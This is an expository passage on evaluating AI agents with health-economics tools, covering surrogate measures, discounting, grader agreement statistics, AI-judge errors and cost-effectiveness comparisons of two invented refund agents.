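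Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also trigger fatal rhythms, a risk that counting extra beats could not detect.

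The link between extra heartbeats and death was real, but that did not mean removing the extra beats would prevent deaths. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate measure, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve their prediction of the final outcome.

Among cases graded A on the day they closed, customers reopened 5% of P's and 10% of Q's. The closing-day grade therefore fails Prentice's test, because an A from Q is less likely to last than an A from P. Reopenings within seven days would also be a poor substitute, because they don't differ between the agents. The shop could look for an early check that does predict reopening, such as whether the message to the customer states the amount and the payment date, and test it on a later batch of cases. It should repeat the test whenever it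 changes the agent, because a new agent may fail in ways the old check doesn't detect.

### Automatic tests and whole-work review

Automatic tests are the most common stand-in for the quality of an agent's code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared them with a review of the whole work. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests the original human programmers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the results, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

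All four passing results lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's unfinished work was probably still useful. Four results are too few to generalise from, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

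*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) compares maintainers' reviews of AI-written patches with automatic test results. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the pass rates on automatic tests, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

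The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, which human programmers normally do. The study is good evidence that passing tests is a weak proxy for a maintainer's approval, but approval is itself a proxy for how the code will perform later. METR did not track how any of the code performed in use, so neither study measured delayed quality directly.

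### Coding output, releases and reverted changes

Companies often measure coding agents by how much code their programmers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how much of the increase in code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by only 30%.

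Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

Commits are therefore a poor stand-in for finished software. The study provides much less evidence about the software's quality, because it has only indirect measures of it, such as ratings and downloads. Low early use might mean that the extra apps are poor or that people need more than three months to find them, and the data cannot show which.

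*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct sign of trouble after merging. It studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

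The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly over the period. Within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The rate at which changes are reversed is weak evidence about damage that takes longer to appear, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were looking at less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, according to estimates that account for how heavily developers used AI. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They describe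 their measures as short-term proxies that miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain.

A company could label each change when it merges, then record every later fix, failure and hour of repair against it for a year. Changes merged less than a year before the analysis would count as censored.

### Discounting later results

Health economists usually give less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. One reason is that most people prefer to have good things sooner, and another is that a health service could use the same money for something else in the meantime. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year, for both costs and QALYs. The present value of a benefit that arrives in t years is:

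present value = benefit / 1.035^t

One QALY gained ten years from now counts as 0.71 today, and one gained in 30 years counts as 0.36. For some treatments that restore very ill people to nearly full health for a long time, NICE can use a rate of 1.5%, which raises the value of the QALY in 30 years to 0.64. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a treatment with distant benefits looks worthwhile.

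Discounting makes almost no difference to the scores of agent work measured in weeks. At 3.5% a year, a 30-day delay lowers the value of a result by 0.3%. A month's wait for a refund may upset a customer far more than that figure implies, so the shop should include the wait itself in the value weights, for example by adding an outcome state for correct payments that arrive late.

Discounting matters when the effects of an agent's work last for years. If an agent builds a program that saves an office 100 hours of work at the end of each year for ten years, the total at NICE's annual rate of 3.5% is about 832 hours instead of 1,000. A private company might use a higher rate. Discounting also reduces the weight of later harms. At NICE's rate, a security flaw that causes damage in 20 years would count for about half as much as one that causes the same damage today. An evaluator who discounts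 should therefore also report the undiscounted harms and when they are likely to occur.

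## Scoring results that people disagree about

Waiting longer settles some disagreements about an agent's work, but not all. In the case of the coat returned two days late, both supervisors know exactly what the agent did and still grade it differently. Before scoring a run like this, the evaluator needs to find out what the graders disagree about.

| Disagreement about | Example from the refund shop | What to do |
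|---|---|---|
| What happened | One grader thinks the customer got the money, and another thinks the bank blocked it | Gather evidence, such as the payment ledger |
| Whether it meets the standard | Both know that the message left out the payment date, but only one calls that a defect | Rewrite the criterion and grade the run again |
| What it is worth | Managers welcome a half-finished case, but customers see little benefit in it | Keep the views apart and report each one |

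A dispute about facts can look like a dispute about values, so before grading, graders should write down the facts they are relying on. Rewriting a criterion can be a policy decision. For example, someone with authority over a shop's returns policy has to decide whether a hospital stay excuses a late return. If the shop would accept either decision, the grader should accept both.

*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to grade three agents on 62 tasks. A program checks everything that has an explicit rule or reference value. Two AI judges independently score the rest, such as the quality of an argument, and experts review any large disagreement. The researchers also check that the graders had the right task, reference data and record of the run, and report grading problems separately from the agent's score. Adjustments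 after expert review lowered the overall scores of all three agents.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of runs to which two graders give the same grade. It can be misleading when nearly all runs pass. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 runs, and each fails three of them, but never the same three. They agree on 94 runs, which sounds good. However, two graders who each picked three runs to fail at random would agree about as often:

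expected agreement = 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ −0.03

If each grader had passed half of the runs and the two had still agreed on 94, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.88. In the first case the graders never agreed on a failure, so the shop should look at the six disputed runs before it trusts either grader.

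Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between grades of the same run, and D_e is what the average disagreement would be if someone shuffled all the grades among the runs. Alpha still works when some grades are missing, and it can give large disagreements more weight. For numerical scores, it measures disagreement as the squared difference between grades. With the shop's value weights, a disagreement between states A and D therefore counts 25 times as much as one between A and B.

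For numerical scores, evaluators can also use the intraclass correlation, with runs in place of tasks and graders in place of repeated runs. The version that measures absolute agreement gives a lower value when one grader always scores 0.2 below another, even if both rank the runs in the same order.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends choosing the statistic to suit the grading design:

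| Grading design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two graders for every run, with pass or fail or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more graders, the same number for each run, with pass or fail or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa, a version for more graders |
| Three or more graders with ordered states or numerical scores, or any design with missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha |
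| The same two graders for every run, with numerical scores | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |

Caban also proposes minimum values for alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The lowest comes from Krippendorff's own guidance, and the other two are Caban's. Caban argues that if experts cannot reach the minimum, the evaluator should conclude that the criterion is too vague rather than lower the minimum.

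In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. The sample was chosen to cover known failings, so it doesn't show how common the omission is in the whole field. Caban and three AI models also coded the papers independently. They agreed well on which statistic a paper had reported (α = 0.834), but much less on whether that statistic suited the paper's design (α = 0.536), because judging suitability required them to apply a standard rather than look up the answer in the paper. One overall agreement figure would have hidden this difference, so the shop should measure agreement separately for each criterion.

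### Why experts disagree about research proposals

Research proposals are especially hard to grade because nobody knows how the research would turn out. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety experiments. Anthropic explains that they had to use agreement with people as the measure because there was no outside answer to check against.

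Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

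| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

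Careful reading, clearer text or better knowledge of earlier work could have settled about a third of these disagreements. A clearer scoring guide might have settled another 5%. The different weights reflect disagreement about worth. The different expectations concern facts, but nobody can check them until someone runs the experiments, so an evaluator who needs a score today should report those views separately too.

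After discussion, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence. The researchers had not spoken to the other pair, so persuasion between the pairs does not explain the rise. Discussion may have helped people recognise which of their judgments were sound more than it improved the judgments themselves. Averaging the scores that two partners gave before they talked produced 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for one confident researcher. If one partner has misread a proposal, an average keeps half of the error, while a conversation can remove it. The 68% figure comes from only 58 comparisons, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

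For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. A score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely outside the range of guessing, and one of 19 models might reach it by luck. But Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which is some evidence of real skill. More reasoning also improved its score by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

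These scores measure agreement with a small group of people who worked quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models could not search the web. More time or better tools might raise both the researchers' and the models' scores.

Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgment by experimental results instead of experts' preferences, and the best model it tested beat the expert baseline. For each task, that baseline was the best attempt from among at least two experienced researchers, who had the same computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models and first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. *TasteVal* and *TASTE* use different tasks, so their results do not conflict. A model that predicts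 experts' preferences poorly may still choose good experiments.

### How AI judges err

Baig and colleagues found faults in how models judge proposals. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by as much as 25 percentage points, although part of that change was ordinary variation between answers. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

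The models also weighed the criteria differently from the researchers. When the same five models rated which proposal in each pair was more important, their ratings closely matched their own preferences but were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices better than their importance ratings did, but had little relation to the models' own preferences. The models could apparently recognise novelty but gave it little weight. An evaluator who wants an AI judge to follow a particular group's values should therefore state how much weight each criterion gets and check that the judge applies those weights.

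An AI judge may also give a reason that has no basis in the work. Caban asked the three AI coders to quote the sentence that supported each of their answers, and 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. A program can catch these by searching the paper for each quotation.

A grading program that only looks for the word "Paris" would always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about France's capital. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed well with each other (κ = 0.835), while a grader that searched for expected words agreed with them hardly more often than chance (0.049). A single AI judge agreed with the people better (0.567) than a panel of three did (0.432), so adding judges does not always help.

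An AI judge may agree with people as closely as they agree with each other and still be too imprecise to compare agents. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had people and AI judges talk with the same chatbot and score it from 0 to 1. Scores from two people differed by 0.201 on average, and scores from a person and an AI judge by 0.188. The AI judges therefore disagreed with people no more than people disagreed with each other, but a gap of 0.2 could hide an important difference between two agents. Each rater also had a separate conversation, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations rather than from how the raters judged them.

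Cases where two judges agree can't show which one is closer to people's views, so *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used pairs of runs that two AI judges had ranked in opposite orders. People sided with the judge that used a detailed rubric 63% of the time, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The shop could likewise send employees the refund cases on which its judges disagree, along with a few random cases to catch errors that the judges share.

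### How errors in the judge and the simulated user compound

A refund agent has to talk to customers, and evaluators often use another AI model to play the customer. The judge then grades a conversation that may not resemble a real one. Caban describes the combined effect with a simple formula:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the real job, V₂ measures how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ measures how well the judge agrees with an independent human reference. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, at most 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

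Caban cites research on τ-bench in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. On the benchmark's shopping tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. This error averaged 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

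Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that the errors at each stage are independent, but models from the same company may share a bias. The three quantities also measure different things, so multiplying an agent's score by 0.42 does not give its true performance. Errors can also cancel, for example if the simulated customers are too difficult and the judge is too lenient.

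The formula is still a useful reminder that a better judge cannot make up for a bad simulation. If a simulated customer politely accepts a wrongful refusal, two judges may agree perfectly about a conversation that no real customer would have had. The shop can test for this by having employees play the customers in a sample of cases and grade those cases without seeing the AI judge's marks. If this reverses the ranking of the two agents, the shop should not rely on the automatic comparison.

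### Rejected results and disputed credit

People sometimes reject an agent's result even though much of the work behind it is sound. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. A graded record could list the engineering as done and the research result as rejected, with the original authors' reasons. An error in the analysis should count against the agent whoever is judging, but disagreement about which experiments mattered is a reason to ask other experts too. The original authors knew their questions well, but their judgments of two cases cannot show how often other researchers would reject such work.

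People also dispute who deserves credit for a result. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific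 discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, since two groups can find the same thing independently. Records of the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents could show how much people guided the search. Before reading those records, an evaluator should write down how much guidance is compatible with calling the discovery Claude's own. The value of the finding is a separate matter, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. An evaluator could record that the agents found the enzyme system and mark the agents' independence as disputed, without lowering the score for the finding.

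### Averaging the views or reporting a range

Averaging works well when graders are trying to measure the same thing and make independent errors. If r is the reliability of one grader's scores, as measured by the intraclass correlation, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Jung and Na found a reliability of 0.29 for a single AI judge. The formula gives 0.93 for the average of 32 judges, which matches their result. But averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, and a reliable average can hide real differences in what users need. In one example, a judge playing a technology executive gave a troubleshooting reply 0.4 because it ignored the error code, while a judge playing a student gave the same reply 0.8 because it was clear. Neither kind of user could tell what to expect from the average of 0.6.

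When people disagree about worth, the evaluator should calculate the result for each group and see whether the decision changes. In the invented refund example, customers value a partly done case (state C) at 0.1 and managers value it at 0.6. If a payment to the wrong person (state E) still has a value of 0, agent Q's lead over agent P is:

| | C = 0.1 | C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades on the day the runs ended | 0.094 | 0.084 |
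| Grades after 30 days of follow-up | 0.058 | 0.068 |

Q leads in every case, so the shop can report both views and leave the dispute unsettled. It cannot do the same with state E. Suppose customers value a wrong payment at −5, because they expect the shop to pay them again, while managers value it at −20. With C back at 0.4 and the grades after follow-up, the results are:

| Value weight of E | Q's lead | Better on average |
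|---|---|---|
| −5 (customers) | 0.039 | Q |
| −12.5 (average of the two) | 0.0015 | Almost equal |
| −20 (managers) | −0.036 | P |

Averaging the two values makes the agents look almost interchangeable, although neither customers nor managers think they are. It also gives the two groups equal influence, which nobody decided they should have.

One person with extreme views can make a range too wide to help anyone choose. The shop should therefore report each group's typical value, the number of people asked and how much they differed, and list extreme answers separately. Whoever is responsible for choosing an agent should state which value of E they used and why. The dispute over state C would affect the choice only if that person valued a wrong payment between −11.6 and −13.6.

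## Comparing added value with added cost

So far, the refund example has compared the agents' results without their costs. In the same invented example, agent P costs the shop $0.50 a case and agent Q costs $1.20, so the shop has to decide whether Q's results justify another $0.70. Health economists approach this kind of decision in five steps:

1. Choose the comparator, which is what the buyer would use instead.
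2. Count all the costs of each option, including model use, human checking and repair.
3. Calculate the extra cost and the extra value of each option against its comparator.
4. Discard any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on both cost and value and better on one of them.
5. For the rest, divide the extra cost by the extra value to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), and compare it with a threshold, the most the buyer will pay for one more unit of value.

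### Choosing the comparator

A comparator should be something the buyer could choose. Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation*, recommend comparing a new treatment with the care that patients would otherwise get. A sham procedure can help researchers test whether a treatment works, but no health service would pay for one, so a cost comparison against it is hard to use.

Suppose the shop compares Q with leaving every case untouched, which costs nothing and has a value of 0. Before any cases reopen, and with payments to the wrong person (state E) valued at 0, Q is worth 0.848 full completions per case, so each one costs $1.20 / 0.848 = $1.42. But P provides most of that benefit for less than half the price. Q adds only 0.848 − 0.760 = 0.088 full completions per case over P and costs $0.70 more, so each extra full completion costs $0.70 / 0.088 = $7.95.

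### Counting the costs

The total cost depends on whose costs the evaluator includes. Abbott and colleagues distinguish the price an insurer or government pays for a treatment, the costs to the whole health system, and the costs to society, including patients' expenses and lost work. For the shop, the narrowest total is the model provider's bill. A broader total adds employees' time, and the broadest also adds the time customers spend waiting and complaining.

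The model bill can be hard to predict. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on agents' costs, Liu and Li (2026) explain that an agent usually resends its earlier work to the model at each step, so the final answer accounts for only a small part of the bill. Failed runs can cost as much as successful ones. They also warn that a cheaper agent can raise the total cost of a job if people have to redo more of its work, and that existing tests don't track whether savings on the model shift costs to the people who review its output.

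Checking can easily cost as much as the agent. If an employee earns $24 an hour and spends one minute on each case, checking costs $0.40 a case. Setup costs matter too, especially for a small shop. If Q cost $2,000 more than P to install but gained the shop $0.18 per case, the shop would need about 11,000 cases to recover the extra cost.

Repair is easy to count twice. A case that the agent hands back half-finished has a value weight of 0.4 because an employee has to finish it, so adding the employee's wages to the agent's cost would count the same work again. The evaluator can include repair in either the value weights or the costs, but should make the same choice for every option. In the refund example, the value weights cover repair, while the $0.50 and $1.20 cover model use and checking, so the cost difference stays at $0.70 when customers reopen cases.

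### The refund agents' ICERs

The shop will pay up to $10 for one more full completion. Q's ICER is $7.95 when calculated with grades from the day the runs ended, so Q is worth its higher price. After 30 days of follow-up, Q's lead falls to 0.064 because customers reopen more of its cases, and the ICER rises to $0.70 / 0.064 = $10.94. Q still does better work on average, but the improvement now costs more than the shop will pay.

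Both figures assume that a wrong payment is no worse than leaving a case untouched. If the shop instead gives a wrong payment a value weight of −20, Q's average before follow-up is 0.012 below P's. Q then costs more than P and delivers less value, so P dominates Q and the shop can choose P without a threshold.

### The cost-effectiveness plane

Health economists plot these comparisons on a graph called the cost-effectiveness plane. The comparator sits at the centre, with extra value on the horizontal axis and extra cost on the vertical axis. A new option can fall in any of four quarters:

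- **Top right: more value, higher cost.** The buyer should choose the new option if its ICER is below the threshold. Q starts here when wrong payments have a value of 0.
- **Bottom right: more value, lower cost.** The new option dominates the comparator.
- **Top left: less value, higher cost.** The comparator dominates the new option. Q lands here when a wrong payment has a value of −20.
- **Bottom left: less value, lower cost.** The ICER is the money saved for each unit of value lost, so the buyer should choose the new option only if the ICER is above the threshold.

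The test reverses in the bottom left quarter. If the shop already uses Q and considers changing to P, it would save $0.70 and lose 0.088 full completions per case, before follow-up. The ICER is again $7.95, but it is now the amount saved for each full completion lost. A shop that values a full completion at $10 should keep Q.

A negative ICER is even harder to interpret. Abbott and colleagues call it a trap, because it can mean either that the new option is better and cheaper or that it is worse and more expensive. With wrong payments at −20, Q is worse than P and costs more. The shop would get an ICER of about −$58 for switching from P to Q ($0.70 / −0.012) and the same ICER for switching from Q to P (−$0.70 / 0.012).

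The size of a negative ICER doesn't indicate how good an option is either. An option that saves $10 and adds one full completion has an ICER of −$10. One that saves $10 and adds two is better, but its ICER is closer to zero, at −$5. One that saves $20 and adds one is also better than the first, but its ICER is further from zero, at −$20.

### Net benefit

Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed an alternative that avoids dividing by the extra value. They wanted a better way to analyse uncertainty, because confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are unsuitable in many situations. Net benefit puts cost and value in the same unit:

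net benefit in money = threshold × value − cost

net benefit in units of value = value − cost / threshold

The option with the highest net benefit is the best choice in every quadrant of the cost-effectiveness plane. *Cost-effectiveness of chronic fatigue self-management versus usual care*, a report of a small trial, used net benefit because a negative ICER would not have shown which treatment was better.

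A study of hernia prevention shows how the measures relate. *A Cost-Utility Analysis of Mesh Prophylaxis in the Prevention of Incisional Hernias* compared usual closure of a surgical opening with closure that added a supporting mesh. The mesh cost an extra £2,139 and gained about 0.0167 QALYs, giving an ICER of £128,356. At £30,000 per QALY, the gain was worth £500, so the net benefit was £500 − £2,139 = −£1,639, equivalent to losing 0.055 QALYs per patient.

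For the refund agents, the shop multiplies Q's extra value by $10 and subtracts $0.70:

| Value weight of E | Grades used | Q's extra value | ICER | Q's extra net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day the runs ended | 0.088 | $7.95 | $0.18 |
| 0 | After 30 days | 0.064 | $10.94 | −$0.06 |
| −20 | Day the runs ended | −0.012 | P dominates | −$0.82 |

Q has to add at least 0.07 full completions per case to be worth its price. Before follow-up, it is not worth its price if the value weight of a wrong payment is below −3.6. The limit was −17.6 when cost was ignored, so with cost included, a much smaller penalty for wrong payments is enough to make Q not worth choosing.

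After follow-up, the shop no longer has to settle how bad a wrong payment is. Customers valued one at −5 and managers at −20, but Q loses even at 0. The disagreement over partly done cases doesn't matter either, because Q's lead is 0.058 with the customers' value and 0.068 with the managers', both below 0.07. However, with wrong payments valued at 0, Q loses by only six cents a case, the cost of nine seconds of an employee's time at $24 an hour. The agents would be equal if P's cases each needed nine seconds more checking than the shop assumed.

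Net benefit can also be calculated for each run. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* defines it for each patient as the threshold times the patient's outcome, minus the patient's cost. A full resolution by Q has a net benefit of $10 − $1.20 = $8.80, and a wrong payment valued at −20 has a net benefit of −20 × $10 − $1.20 = −$201.20. The agent's net benefit is the average over all its runs, so evaluators can use ordinary statistical methods for comparing averages.

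### Where a threshold comes from

A threshold should reflect opportunity cost, the benefit the buyer gives up by not spending the money elsewhere. Suppose a health service with a fixed budget could gain one QALY for every £20,000 it spent on other care. If it bought a medicine costing £33,000 per QALY instead, then for each QALY the medicine's patients gained, other patients, who are hard to identify, would lose 1.65.

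Many other considerations can affect the number, as in England's health service. In December 2025, the government announced that NICE's standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year as a result, on top of about 70. The hernia mesh would still not justify its added cost, because its net benefit would be about −£1,556 even at £35,000 per QALY.

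NICE's stated reason for the change was to improve the operating environment for drug companies in the UK. Its chief executive said that government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), points out that the change was part of a trade agreement under which the United States would charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. OHE agrees that elected ministers arguably should set the threshold and welcomes a formal way to change it. But it asks whether any evidence supported the new figures and whether the extra spending on medicines will come at the expense of other care. It also wants limits on ministers' power so that they cannot influence how NICE applies the threshold.

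Support for industry may be a legitimate aim, but it doesn't change how much health the same money could buy elsewhere. If the budget stays fixed and other care provides a QALY for less than the new threshold, approving more expensive medicines will reduce the population's total health. If the government adds money, other public services or taxpayers bear the loss instead.

NICE also uses different thresholds for different purposes. The new range applies only to medicines and technologies assessed through its technology appraisals. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. Each pound spent displaces the same amount of health elsewhere either way, so the higher threshold reflects a decision to give these patients priority.

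A firm can start by setting its threshold at the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same work done. If an employee on $24 an hour takes 25 minutes to resolve a refund, an agent that fully completes the task saves $10 of labour. That threshold is sensible if the employee has other useful work to do, but too high if the saved time is wasted. The firm could also start with a contractor's price per case.

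If money is short, the firm should compare the agent with its other projects. Suppose the shop could spend its remaining budget on better order software and gain the equivalent of one full completion for every $6. Its threshold should then be $6, and Q is too expensive even at $7.95. The shop should choose the threshold before seeing the ICERs, because otherwise a manager who prefers Q could decide that a full completion is worth $11.

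### Plotting accuracy against cost

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three coding agents on 164 programming problems because the papers introducing them had not made cost a main result. They found that agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of almost 100. One elaborate agent cost over 50 times as much as retrying the same model with gradually more randomness, and none of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than this simple method.

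Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier through the best agents. The frontier excludes dominated agents and any agent that a mixture of two others can beat. Suppose a third refund agent costs $1.00 a case and has an average value of 0.80. Neither P nor Q dominates it, but the shop could send five-sevenths of its cases to Q and the rest to P. It would still pay $1.00 a case and would get an average value of 0.823, so it has no reason to use the third agent.

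A frontier can show a buyer which agents to discard, but the buyer still needs another way to choose among the rest. Both P and Q are on the frontier when wrong payments have a value of 0, so the shop needs its $10 threshold to choose between them. Value per run would be a better axis for the graph than accuracy, which has the weaknesses of any pass-or-fail score.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined cost and accuracy in a single number. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost of a correct answer is therefore:

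cost-of-pass = C / R

If only a full resolution counts as a success, P's cost-of-pass is $0.50 / 0.60 = $0.83 and Q's is $1.20 / 0.70 = $1.71. P looks about twice as good on this measure, even though Q has the higher net benefit before follow-up is included and with wrong payments set at 0. Cost-of-pass is the average cost per success and doesn't include how much the buyer would pay for additional successes. It suits someone who can cheaply recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears.

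In this calculation, the only cost of a failure is the cost of trying again. If Q's two wrong payments had been harmless failures, its cost-of-pass would still be $1.71. But trying again does not recover money sent to the wrong person. With a value weight of −20 and a threshold of $10, each wrong payment costs the shop $200. Two in 400 runs add $1.00 to the average cost of a run, which raises Q's cost-of-pass to $2.20 / 0.70 = $3.14.

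Erol and colleagues show how far results can be distorted when wrong answers carry no penalty. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the cost of a guess. They told a small, cheap model to guess on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model, even though the method let a paid expert answer any question for which that was cheaper. The guesser would be useless in practice, because its user couldn't tell which guesses were right.

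They suggest excluding random guessers, shuffling the options to check that answers stay the same, requiring several successes in a row, or adding a cost for failures. They also describe how a customer support centre could add the costs of expert review, corrections and serious errors such as booking the wrong flight. Their main results include none of these costs, and they acknowledge counting only success or failure.

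Other researchers have applied the simple version to agents. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *Efficient Agents*, tested several models on GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants. Four of them are enough to show the problem:

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.6% | $0.023 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.3% | $0.705 | $1.32 |
| o1 | 52.1% | $1.908 | $3.66 |
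| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | $2.190 | $3.54 |

Qwen has by far the lowest cost per correct answer, although it gets more than four in five tasks wrong. Comparing the cost of each extra correct answer leads to a different choice. GPT-4.1 dominates o1, which rules o1 out. Moving from Qwen to GPT-4.1 costs $1.91 per extra correct answer, and moving from GPT-4.1 to Claude costs $17.49. A buyer who values a correct answer at $10 and is not harmed by a wrong one should therefore choose GPT-4.1. *Efficient Agents* also gives a lower cost for GPT-4.1, $0.521, which would strengthen that conclusion.

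If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is worth twice as much as it would be if wrong answers did no harm. The move from GPT-4.1 to Claude then costs only $8.75 per unit of value, and the same buyer should choose Claude. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are no guide to what to buy now.

### Putting a price on errors

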